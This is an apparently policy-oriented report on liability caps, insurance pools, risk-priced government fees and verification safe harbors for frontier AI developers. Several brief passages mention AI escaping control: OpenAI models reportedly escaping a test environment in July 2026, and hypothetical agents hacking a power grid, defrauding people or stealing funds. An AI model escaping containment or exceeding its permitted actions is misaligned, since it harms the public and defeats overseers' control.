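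The American Nuclear Society, which supports the Act, argues that many suppliers would have stayed out of the industry without this protection. A company that earned a few thousand dollars from a valve would not have risked a claim for billions. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry group, adds that the arrangement makes processing and settling claims more efficient.

Insurers also benefit from knowing which policies expose them to a nuclear accident. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a meltdown will not trigger hundreds of policies that the same insurer sold to suppliers and neighbours. The insurer can therefore commit as much money as possible to the operator's policy.

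Exclusive liability goes further because it legally shields suppliers from claims, leaving victims only one company to sue. Trout recommends this version for AI.

### Trout's capped liability for AI

Trout would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Legislators might identify them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of biological or other mass-casualty weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure. A developer could still argue that victims had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit their own losses.

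The definition includes near misses, but Trout treats them differently than Weil does. If an agent broke into a power company's control system and did $5 million of damage before engineers stopped it, the developer would owe the $5 million under Trout's rule. Under Weil's, it might also owe billions in punitive damages for the blackout the agent could have caused.

Trout chooses the developer to bear exclusive liability because most of the research he reviews finds that it can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Users can do less as AI systems become more autonomous, and they often know less about the risks than the developer does. But users still make some important decisions. A hospital that let an agent change prescriptions without a doctor's approval would create a risk that the developer might not know about, and exclusive liability would protect the hospital from claims. The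 law could let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital. That would give hospitals a reason to be careful, but it would also bring back some of the litigation that exclusive liability avoids.

#### Why he wants a cap

A cap makes the risk easier to insure because insurers need to know the most they could lose. Without a limit, they would refuse to sell cover or charge more than developers could afford. Trout wants premiums to stay affordable partly because he expects frontier AI to greatly benefit people other than its developers.

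He also argues that a cap need not make developers less careful if it is well above what they could pay on their own and they must insure up to it. The earlier example of a developer with $10 billion of assets and a possible $100 billion accident supports him. That developer spent nothing on care without insurance, but it would spend $100 million if it had to insure up to a $50 billion cap and the insurer could observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly.

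It is harder to assess his claim that raising the cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. The hypothetical figures below show what the claim depends on. In them, an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and the developer or its insurer could pay whatever it owed.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected total cost with no cap | Expected total cost with a $200 billion cap |
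|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 million | 0.5% | $5.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $300 million | 0.2% | $2.3 billion | $700 million |
| $2 billion | 0.01% | $2.1 billion | $2.02 billion |

If only the first three options exist, the developer spends $300 million with or without the cap. Removing the cap adds $1.6 billion to its expected cost without improving safety, as Trout predicts. If the developer can also spend $2 billion on a much more effective precaution, it does so only when there is no cap. Removing the cap then reduces the expected harm from $2 billion to $100 million.

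Trout's argument therefore holds only if no expensive precaution available to developers would greatly reduce the risk of the worst accidents. This is plausible if extra spending adds little safety once a developer has taken the obvious precautions. It is less plausible if a developer could delay a release for a year while researchers learned to test the model properly, because the delay might cost billions and still be worthwhile.

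The $200 billion figure is also about 12 times what Price-Anderson could raise. The act ties its cap to the insurance available to the industry, so the cap rises as insurers and operators can provide more. If lawmakers set the AI cap the same way, it would probably start far below $200 billion.

#### Why he wants insurance to be compulsory

Trout's reasons include the judgment-proof problem and the possibility that competition may favor developers that underestimate the danger. Suppose five companies are considering the same project, which would cause $1 billion of expected harm, but their estimates range from $200 million to $2 billion. The company with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait, so it is likely to release its model first and win the customers. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurance premium would make that company pay according to someone else's estimate.

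Competing insurers could make the same mistake, because the most optimistic one would offer the lowest premium. Trout notes that insurers tend to charge extra when a risk is uncertain, which probably helps them avoid it. He also expects them to pool their money to cover AI catastrophes, as they do for nuclear accidents, so they would have no competitors to undercut. A single pool might overcharge developers, so Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to insure one another.

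Compulsory insurance would also stop the safest developers from leaving the pool if they thought the average premium was too high for them. Trout expects insurers to supervise developers too, much as nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, supported Trout's 2024 work. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance for AI developers.

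### The designs published in 2026

Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents to companies that meet its safety standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a larger AI insurance market and sketches how it might cover catastrophes. Trout's co-authors include employees of the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC, the insurers and the broker could earn money from such a market, and developers could gain from limits on their liability. Weil is also a co-author, although he opposes caps. Only Trout, the corresponding author, is responsible for every claim in the paper.

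Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the money above that level. They propose layers of cover in which private insurers pay first, the AI industry next and the government last.

CSIS describes this design as having about $500 million of private retention, the same as the private layer in Price-Anderson, and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their diagram illustrative and leave a full treatment to a later paper, so the numbers are best read as a rough guide to scale.

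Even the $500 million first layer would be hard to fill today. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer, and even OpenAI's reported cover falls short of $500 million. In a catastrophe, most of the loss could fall to the top layer, the federal backstop. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would have to cover $79.5 billion of a $100 billion accident.

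Trout and colleagues want the government to commit to the federal backstop before an accident. They cite the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could not meet the insurance requirements in their loans, and flights and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear that if insurers withdrew similarly after an AI disaster that did $100 billion of direct damage, the economy could lose several trillion dollars of output.

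They also argue that a promise made in advance would let the government require developers, in return, to improve security, disclose more about their models or pay premiums. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons. It has less of this bargaining power under Price-Anderson's current top layer, because Congress decides on further relief only after an accident.

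#### CSIS's staged backstop

CSIS wants Congress to design a backstop now but wait for better information before introducing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would first build a database of AI incidents. It would accept anonymous voluntary reports of routine failures, and a new law would require companies to report severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, state insurance regulators would identify which AI losses American businesses cannot insure. Congress could then decide whether it needed a backstop and how large to make it. CSIS also wants the statute to define precisely which events would trigger the backstop, to avoid years of litigation.

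CSIS would eventually place federal money above private insurance and an industry pool, as in the nuclear scheme, so that developers and insurers would lose their own money before taxpayers lost any. CSIS prefers this to the federal terrorism insurance program, which Trout and colleagues describe as a subsidy that may have encouraged moral hazard.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI were exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a private market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will cost the government nothing. Even if the government never paid, an insurer that knew it would cover losses above $20 billion would have little reason to ask how a developer might cause a $100 billion accident.

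Waiting for data also has a drawback. A database would soon show how often chatbots invent refund policies or agents delete files. Congress would learn much less from it about catastrophes, which may not happen even once before Congress has to set the size of the backstop.

Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the CSIS research. Fathom also developed the idea of independent verification organizations, which CSIS recommends alongside the backstop, and one of its employees co-wrote the AIUC report.

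### Mutual pools and catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Shipowners already insure one another through protection and indemnity clubs, which cover liability for oil spills, collisions and damage to ports. Members contribute in advance and may have to pay more after a year of high claims. Reactor owners also have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers the cost of cleaning up their own sites.

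A mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its competitors would benefit too. Its inspectors could also compare practices across companies. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to be independent enough of each member to act as an effective check, and to use the expertise of ordinary insurers. They do not expect those insurers to provide most of the money.

Membership in an insurance mutual can become a condition of doing business, as it has in shipping. According to CSIS, almost all major oil ports require tankers to have the type of insurance that the shipping clubs provide. When the United States and its European allies stopped tankers carrying Iranian oil from getting this insurance in 2012, Iran's oil exports plummeted. Membership in an AI mutual could become similarly important if cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with uninsured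 developers. A developer that failed an inspection might then lose cloud services or customers as well as its insurance.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead of competitors. Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion bond. The investors put $1 billion into a trust and receive higher interest than on an ordinary bond. If a specified AI catastrophe happens before the bond expires, some or all of the $1 billion goes to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

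The main advantage of these bonds is that the money is raised before the accident. A company that has promised to pay a retrospective premium may be bankrupt when the payment falls due. But investors charge a lot to tie up their money against a rare disaster, and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

Bond prices might also show how investors judge the risk. If investors suddenly demanded much higher interest, regulators would have a reason to ask why. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds could replace careful assessment, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Someone would still need to examine the models before investors could judge what the bonds were worth.

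### Where AI differs from nuclear power

American reactors stand at a few dozen known sites, and the NRC licenses every one. It can require operators to carry insurance and join the pool as a condition of running a reactor. No federal agency licenses frontier models in this way, so Congress would have to create some power to stop a developer that refused to join the pool or let its insurance lapse.

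A nuclear accident starts in one place, whereas one defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Exclusive liability would make the developer alone responsible for all the losses from a defect. This would help the insurers of the companies using the model, but thousands of claimants would compete for the money under a single cap. Those companies might get little of it unless the law also overrode contracts that limit what developers owe them.

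A single pool works best if other insurance policies exclude the risk, as they do for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI. They want insurers to at least exclude AI catastrophes from those policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed to add AI exclusions, many of which exclude more than catastrophes. Without a pool, exclusions only leave businesses with less cover.

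Nuclear operators have reasons to be careful besides liability. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, compared with $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the damaged reactor never ran again. An operator can therefore lose a lot of money even if its liability is capped. An AI developer might lose customers and much of its market value after a catastrophe, but it would still have a working model, so a cap could weaken its incentive to be careful more than it weakens a nuclear operator's.

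#### Could a handful of developers pay?

Price-Anderson divides a loss among 95 reactors. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the maximum for a reactor. If the developer responsible for the loss went bankrupt, the other four would each owe $5 billion.

A smaller company could not pay an equal share. A draft bill in Congress counts a company as a large frontier developer if it builds cutting-edge models and has more than $500 million of annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, an equal share of $4 billion would be about eight years of revenue. The pool could base contributions on revenue or training compute instead, but the largest two or three developers would then provide most of the money. It could also let members pay over several years, as the nuclear scheme does. Over seven years, a $4 billion share would be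 about $570 million a year.

It is less certain that the developers would still have the money after an accident. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe could destroy trust in AI as a whole, and that customers could then stop buying, regulators intervene and investors withdraw. Every member's income could then fall just as its payment became due. A company that owns many reactors faces a similar danger if regulators shut them all down after an accident at another plant. The danger is greater for developers that depend on investors to fund their growth.

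The pool would be more reliable if developers paid some of the money in advance or used catastrophe bonds. Either would cost more now than a promise to pay later, and the nuclear scheme is cheap partly because it relies on such promises.

#### Would they police one another?

Trout and colleagues think shared losses would encourage developers to regulate themselves. The incentive would be stronger than in nuclear power in one respect, because the owner of a single reactor pays about 1% of the industry's share of any accident, while a member of a pool of five AI developers would pay 20%.

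Sharing the loss also weakens each developer's incentive to take care, which is already too small. In a $100 billion accident, the developer with $10 billion of assets would ordinarily lose everything it had. With a $500 million retention and a $20 billion pool shared equally by five companies, it would lose only $4.5 billion.

An accident would cost the five companies a total of $20.5 billion. They would want the developer to spend $100 million to halve the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, because that would save them $102.5 million on average. They would not want it to spend another $200 million to reduce the chance to 0.2%, because that would save them only $61.5 million on average, even though it would prevent $300 million of expected harm. The companies would have to bear about $67 billion between them before the second set of precautions was worthwhile for them. A small pool could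 therefore lead its members to demand some precautions but ignore others that would benefit society.

Competition between AI developers would make even this limited policing difficult. Nuclear utilities have mostly served different regions, so one could show another its safety procedures without losing customers. OpenAI would have much more to lose if Anthropic's engineers examined an unreleased model. Members might also use safety rules to keep out new competitors, or go easy on one another because each expected to be inspected by the others.

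A mutual with its own inspectors could keep members' secrets and charge careless developers more. But its members would own it and could choose managers who asked few questions. Trout accepts that self-regulation in nuclear power also depended on peer pressure, the industry's shared reputation and a constant threat of government action. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but the threat would require a government willing to intervene if the mutual failed.

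## Having the government insure developers and charge them according to risk

The nuclear-style designs leave the largest losses to the government, but they do not settle what developers should pay for that protection. Trout addressed this question in 2024 for losses too large for any private insurer to cover. He argues that a government always carries some of this risk, because after a disaster it could not credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue a critical industry. If it charges developers nothing in advance for this protection, they have less reason to be careful.

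He proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join. Developers would pay the government an indemnity fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk, and the government would promise to cover losses that private insurance could not. Weil's punitive damages would also charge developers for disasters that have not happened, but only after a smaller accident and a lawsuit.

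### What a fee based on risk would change

The US government has charged for catastrophe coverage before, though seldom according to risk. Nuclear operators used to pay an indemnity fee for each plant, which Trout says was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed amount. Training staff better did not lower the fee, so the fee could influence the size of the plant a company designed but not how the company ran the plant afterwards.

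Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the federal terrorism insurance program also charges essentially flat rates and that the flood insurance program has struggled to price its risks. Even with flat fees, Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net profit, according to Trout and colleagues.

A fee based on risk could solve the judgment-proof problem in the same way as a compulsory insurance premium that reflected the developer's care. In the earlier example, spending $300 million on precautions would cut the developer's fee from $1 billion to $200 million.

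This works only if the fee falls when a developer becomes more careful. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the developer's algorithms. The factor matters because a developer with better algorithms can train a more capable model on the same hardware. But two developers that used the same effective compute would pay the same fee, even if one of them had spent $300 million on precautions. The fee would discourage large training runs but do little to reward other precautions, much like the nuclear fee. Trout also refers to individualized fees, which could avoid this problem if the people estimating the risk knew how careful each developer was.

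### How a survey would estimate the risk

Under Trout's plan, an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would put a value on the harm from each type of disaster. The probability of each type would come from a regular survey, perhaps once a year. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also take part, as would insurers and government agencies with no conflict of interest. Developers would have to answer the latest survey before training a new frontier model.

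Nobody can check most of these answers against events, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published it in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The formula for a large group is:

Score = ln(f / p) + α × Σ fₖ × ln(qₖ / fₖ)

In the first part, f is the share of the group that chose the same answer as the respondent, p is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part is positive if the answer was more common than the group predicted.

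The second part rewards accurate predictions. For each possible answer k, fₖ is the share that chose it and qₖ is the share the respondent predicted. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The positive weight α determines how much predictions count.

Suppose the agency asks 100 people whether the chance that a particular model will cause a $100 billion disaster is closer to 1% or 0.1%. Forty choose 1% and predict that 35% of the group will choose 1%. Sixty choose 0.1% and predict that 20% of the group will choose 1%. The table gives the scores when α is 1.

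| | Chose 1% | Chose 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of the group | 40% | 60% |
| Group's average prediction of that share | 25% | 74% |
| First part of the score | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Second part of the score | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 0.46 | −0.31 |

The minority earns more because its answer was more common than the group expected. At $10,000 a point, each of the 40 would receive about $4,600 and each of the 60 would lose about $3,100. The gains and losses cancel out when α is 1, so the agency would probably also have to pay everyone a fixed sum to get them to take part.

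Experts do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is 1% expects 35% of the group to agree, while those who believe it is 0.1% expect only 20% of the group to answer 1%. The group's average prediction will therefore be lower than hers, so she expects her true answer to be more common than the group predicted. The same reasoning leads the others to answer 0.1%. This reasoning holds only if respondents expect enough of the group to be honest and have nothing else to gain by lying.

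### Why developers would understate the risk

Developers do benefit from giving a lower estimate, since it reduces the fee. Trout does not specify how the agency should combine the answers. If it takes a simple average, which is 0.46% in the example, the fee for a $100 billion disaster is $460 million. A developer that believed the risk was 1% but answered 0.1% would cut the fee by $9 million.

Trout's first remedy is to make the survey rewards much larger. The developer would expect to lose about half a point by lying, or $5,000 at $10,000 a point. Honesty would pay better only if the reward exceeded about $18 million a point. At that rate, each of the 60 experts who honestly answered 0.1% would lose more than $5 million. The agency would have to limit such large stakes to developers or pay the independent experts enormous fixed sums.

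The other remedy is to leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. A false low answer would then save money only for its competitors. Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because developers could all lower their fees by agreeing to give low answers, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. The remedy removes the reason to understate the risk but may create a reason to exaggerate it. The survey reward would still have to outweigh what a developer could gain by making its competitors pay more.

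### Could the survey go wrong?

Collusion could defeat both remedies. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that respondents whose rewards depend only on their reports can always agree to give whichever answers earn the most. Trout proposes fining colluders heavily and paying whistleblowers modest rewards.

The number of colluders needed depends on the method. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates it for peer prediction, a related family of methods that also reward people by comparing their answers with others'. In examples with 100 respondents, at least 28 or 45 had to collude, depending on the scoring rule and on what counted as successful collusion. A handful of developers could not reach either number alone, though they might if many of the supposedly independent experts hoped to work for them. These calculations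 leave out the money that developers would save on fees.

The group may also be too small. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, notes that honesty is the best strategy in a large enough group, but that the size needed depends on what respondents believed beforehand. The agency cannot know those beliefs, so it could not be sure that 100 experts were enough. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes later versions of the method that work with small groups.

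Public information is another problem, because the method relies on respondents using private knowledge to predict the group's answers. Trout would therefore bar respondents from surveying experts shortly before the official survey. But other researchers already publish surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, and the government's fee would reveal roughly what the group said last time. If respondents all copied these numbers into their predictions, they would weaken the link between holding an opinion and expecting others to share it.

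#### When the experts share the same error

Each respondent's score depends only on the answers respondents give, not on what happens. If all 100 respondents chose 0.1% and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero. If the true chance was 10%, the fee would be a hundredth of what it should be, but none of them would lose money.

Estimates of nuclear risk show how large such errors can be. A government-commissioned study in 1975 estimated that a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. Insurers' premiums implied a rate of about once in 400 years, according to a 1981 study cited by Trout. A later review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. A fee based on the official estimate would have been one-fiftieth of a fee based on the insurers' figure. Premiums usually include something extra for uncertainty, so the insurers may have believed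 the true rate was lower than their prices implied. But unlike survey respondents, they stood to lose money if they guessed too low.

In a market, people who misjudge the risk would lose money. Trout suggested in 2025 that prediction markets might help the government set premiums, but said they needed considerable work. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Neither market works well for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a payout.

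Researchers have run some tests of the truth serum itself. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, and Trout says the available studies agree with the theory. But people answering a survey about chess don't have a $460 million fee to reduce, as a developer might. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation* also raises the question of whether people in experiments respond to the rewards at all. They may be honest anyway, or believe the researchers who tell them that honest answers earn more. If so, the results are weak evidence of how a developer would answer.

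### Is it insurance or a tax?

The fee pays for something that resembles insurance against a $100 billion disaster, because the government could compensate the victims. It provides no coverage for extinction, and Trout accepts that governments are judgment-proof too in that case. Suppose the agency valued the loss from extinction at $1,000 trillion, and the survey's estimate of the chance that one training run would cause it was one in a million. The developer would owe $1 billion. If officials chose a value ten times higher, the developer would owe $10 billion, and nobody could ever use claims to check which figure was right.

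Trout writes that the program can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others. This term describes the fee for extinction better than "insurance" does. It also fits his proposal that the government spend the fees on AI programs in the public interest. Ten training runs a year at $460 million each would raise $46 billion over a decade, but if the government had spent it all before a disaster, taxpayers would have to pay the whole $100 billion.

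If the charge buys an indemnity, a developer that has paid for a training run owes no further damages for covered losses when that model causes an accident. It might then spend less on guarding the model's weights or monitoring users after release, unless it expected this to show up in the next survey. A tax could leave the developer liable as well. But a developer able to pay damages would then pay twice for the same risk, unless the government reduced the tax by the damages the developer could expect to pay.

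#### Spending the fees on safety research

Safety research could reduce every developer's fee, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Trout would use some of the fee revenue to match developers' contributions through quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. Under this method, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions.

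If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula thus directs public money to research that several developers value. It also rewards developers for contributing to projects that others fund. Once four developers had given $1 million each, a fifth developer's $1 million would increase the project's budget by $9 million.

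The same formula rewards fraud. The developer that gave $5 million alone could split it among five shell companies and attract $20 million of public money. Developers could also agree to support one another's favorite projects. Trout acknowledges both dangers and calls for basic defenses, but the government would have only a few contributors to compare when looking for suspicious patterns. Developers might also favor research that lowers the survey's risk estimate over research that could reveal new dangers.

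### Pricing the risk instead of inspecting the developer

Trout argues that the survey would be cheaper than government estimates and inspections, and would gather more of developers' private information. Developers could reveal how dangerous they thought their models were without handing over sensitive technical details. He also expects them to cooperate more willingly with the survey than with inspectors.

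The independent majority that keeps the answers honest would dilute this private information. Suppose five developers knew of a serious danger and answered 1%, while 95 outsiders answered 0.1%. The average would be 0.145%, and the fee would be $145 million instead of the $1 billion implied by the developers' answer. In Prelec's theory, the best-informed respondents earn the highest scores, so the agency could give their answers more weight. But that would give developers more influence over the fee.

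Even an accurate fee would not show what was wrong. An inspector might notice a weak test environment, such as the one OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026, and demand repairs, while a survey respondent who had never seen it could only guess at the risk. A regulator with the power to license training runs could also refuse to allow one that experts thought had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, whereas this program would let a developer start it if it could afford the $1 billion fee.

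Some oversight would remain. The government would need to know when developers were training large models, how much computing power they used and how efficient their algorithms were. It would need to check what developers reported, since each figure would affect the fee. Developers would also learn from the survey questions which disasters the government wanted them to prevent. Trout does not intend the program to replace regulation entirely, and he expects better risk estimates to make good rules easier to write.

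An insurer can also base its prices on inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers American reactors, adds surcharges to its premiums based on what its engineers find at each plant. A government insurer could do the same, but it would then need the expert inspectors that the survey was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Cristian Trout*, a later page inviting researchers to work with him, Trout treats the pricing problem as unsolved. He calls it the critical challenge in designing a good federal backstop and warns that a bad design would simply subsidize AI companies. He suggests comparing sophisticated pricing without extra security rules to mandatory security measures without any attempt to price the risk. The government could set security rules without knowing whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 0.1%, but officials would have to know which precautions worked and check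 that developers took them.

Neither version appears close to becoming law. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also proposes government insurance modeled on Price-Anderson, because AI harms do not fit the usual ways of pricing risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges that a government backstop could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects of the arrangements it compares, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

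## Limiting liability in exchange for outside verification

Trout's program would use a survey to price a developer's risk and involve little direct inspection. Under other proposals, a developer would hire a licensed private body to check its safety practices and, if it passed, would get some legal protection when victims sued. Most of the bills call this body an independent verification organization (IVO).

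*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such an exchange for frontier developers. Dean Ball was then a fellow at several research organizations, including Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs. State bills with a similar aim differ greatly in how much liability they would remove and how much verification they would require in return.

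### How Ball's exchange would work

A legislature would create a commission to license the private bodies. Applicants would have to show technical expertise and independence from the AI industry. Each licensed body would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose which body to join, if any. The body would audit its members once a year and could withdraw liability protection from any that broke its rules.

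A certified developer would owe no tort damages for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. Suppose a criminal used a certified developer's model to write malware that shut down a port. The port's owners could sue the criminal but not the developer, even if a reasonably careful developer would have blocked the criminal's requests. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

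Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people. His safe harbor would therefore not have protected OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Some cases would be harder to classify. If a user asked an agent to raise money for a business and the agent stole it, a court would have to decide whether the user had misused the model.

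The full safe harbor would apply even if a terrorist used a model to start an epidemic. The terrorist could not pay for the damage, and Ball's outline includes no insurance requirement or compensation fund, so the victims would bear almost all of the loss. He accepts that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, a certified developer might have no protection, or it might have a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, which a court must accept unless the victim disproves it. The first option would leave a developer's liability for catastrophic losses unchanged.

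### Why Ball would limit lawsuits

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that a company cannot pay for everything people do with a technology the rest of the economy depends on. Under negligence law, liability is also limited to harms a company could reasonably have foreseen. Since people use intelligence in everything they do, he sees no clear limit to the misuse an AI developer might foresee.

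The comparison has a weakness. A phone company has no practical way to stop callers from planning crimes, while a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for users who keep making them. Ball agrees that developers should do both, and lists them among the tasks for which only developers could take primary responsibility. He would have private verifiers, rather than courts, require them.

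Ball's other objections concern how courts work. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, regardless of who was most at fault. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business using Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company for the victim to sue. Judges and juries without technical expertise would also write the first safety standards for AI, in whatever order cases reached them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by many months while they compete with China.

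He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays people who cannot sue in the ordinary way, whereas his proposal would give victims of misuse nothing in place of a claim against the developer. The figures are therefore better evidence for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund than for a safe harbor alone.

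Ball also opposes leaving the job to a single government regulator. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups whose work AI threatens could lobby it to slow the technology down, and it might lack money and modern tools. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has too little funding and outdated computer systems for enforcing the export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls. Competing private bodies could raise money from philanthropists, use AI in their inspections and specialize in particular kinds of model. Developers might also share sensitive information more willingly with a neutral private body than with a government that could use it against them.

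### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress made a similar exchange after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies that sold security products feared enormous claims if a product failed to stop an attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets companies submit anti-terrorism products to the Department of Homeland Security for review. If the department approves a product, the company's liability after an act of terrorism cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry, and victims cannot claim punitive damages. If the product passes a further review, the company gains a stronger defense, which victims can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the company's application.

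Ball does not cite the Act, but it resembles his proposal because both protect a company from claims over harm that someone else intended. Unlike his proposal, the Act requires insurance, so some money remains for victims. The department also reviews each product itself instead of licensing private bodies to compete for the work. Its task is easier in one respect than verifying a frontier model. Reviewers can test whether a baggage scanner serves its single purpose, but a frontier model has so many uses that a verifier could test only some of the ways to misuse it.

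### What verified developers would gain in three states

Connecticut, Ohio and California have each considered giving a legal benefit to companies that pass an outside check. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) and California's SB 813 are now law, while the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is a bill. Fathom has promoted all three. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists a Fathom witness who supported the Ohio bill.

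| Law or bill | Status | Benefit to a verified company | What a victim would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Enacted; pilot program starts in October 2027 | Verification supports the company's case as evidence | The ordinary case, against that evidence |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Committee hearings in March 2026 | Presumption that the company is not liable | Specific misconduct that caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence |
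| California, SB 813 in May 2025 | Replaced by later versions | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | That the developer did not take reasonable care |
| California, SB 813 as signed | Enacted in September 2026 | A court can consider the audit | The ordinary case |

#### Ohio's presumption against liability

Under Ohio's bill, the attorney general would license each IVO to check for particular risks. If a verified model later caused personal injury or property damage through one of those risks, the court would presume that the companies that developed and deployed it were not liable. The presumption would also apply to harm that a model caused on its own, which Ball's safe harbor does not clearly cover.

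A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually require. The victim would have to show that the company committed misconduct listed in the bill and that this misconduct helped cause the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, failing to report newly identified risks and failing to make repairs the IVO ordered.

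Ordinary negligence is not on the list. Suppose an intruder used a flaw in a verified model to disable a hospital's computers, and careful engineers would have found the flaw. If the developer had told the IVO everything it knew and followed every instruction, the hospital would probably lose its case. Ohio's rebuttable presumption is therefore closer to an immunity with exceptions. It also has no upper limit, so it would apply equally to a $1 million loss and a $100 billion one.

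The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few civil cases, at least in the near term.

#### California's safe harbor did not survive

California's SB 813 once offered developers much more protection from liability than it does now. Pillsbury, a law firm, described an early version as a "certification shield" that gave certified developers an affirmative defense against some claims. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 version presumed that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

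The governor signed a very different law on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit performed to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Courts deciding negligence cases already consider whether the defendant followed industry standards, so this adds little. An audit could also hurt the developer, since a victim might use the report to show that the developer knew about a weakness and did not fix it.

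The law mainly creates a list of approved auditors, and no developer has to hire one. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. BSA, a trade group for software companies, complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs.

#### Connecticut's pilot program

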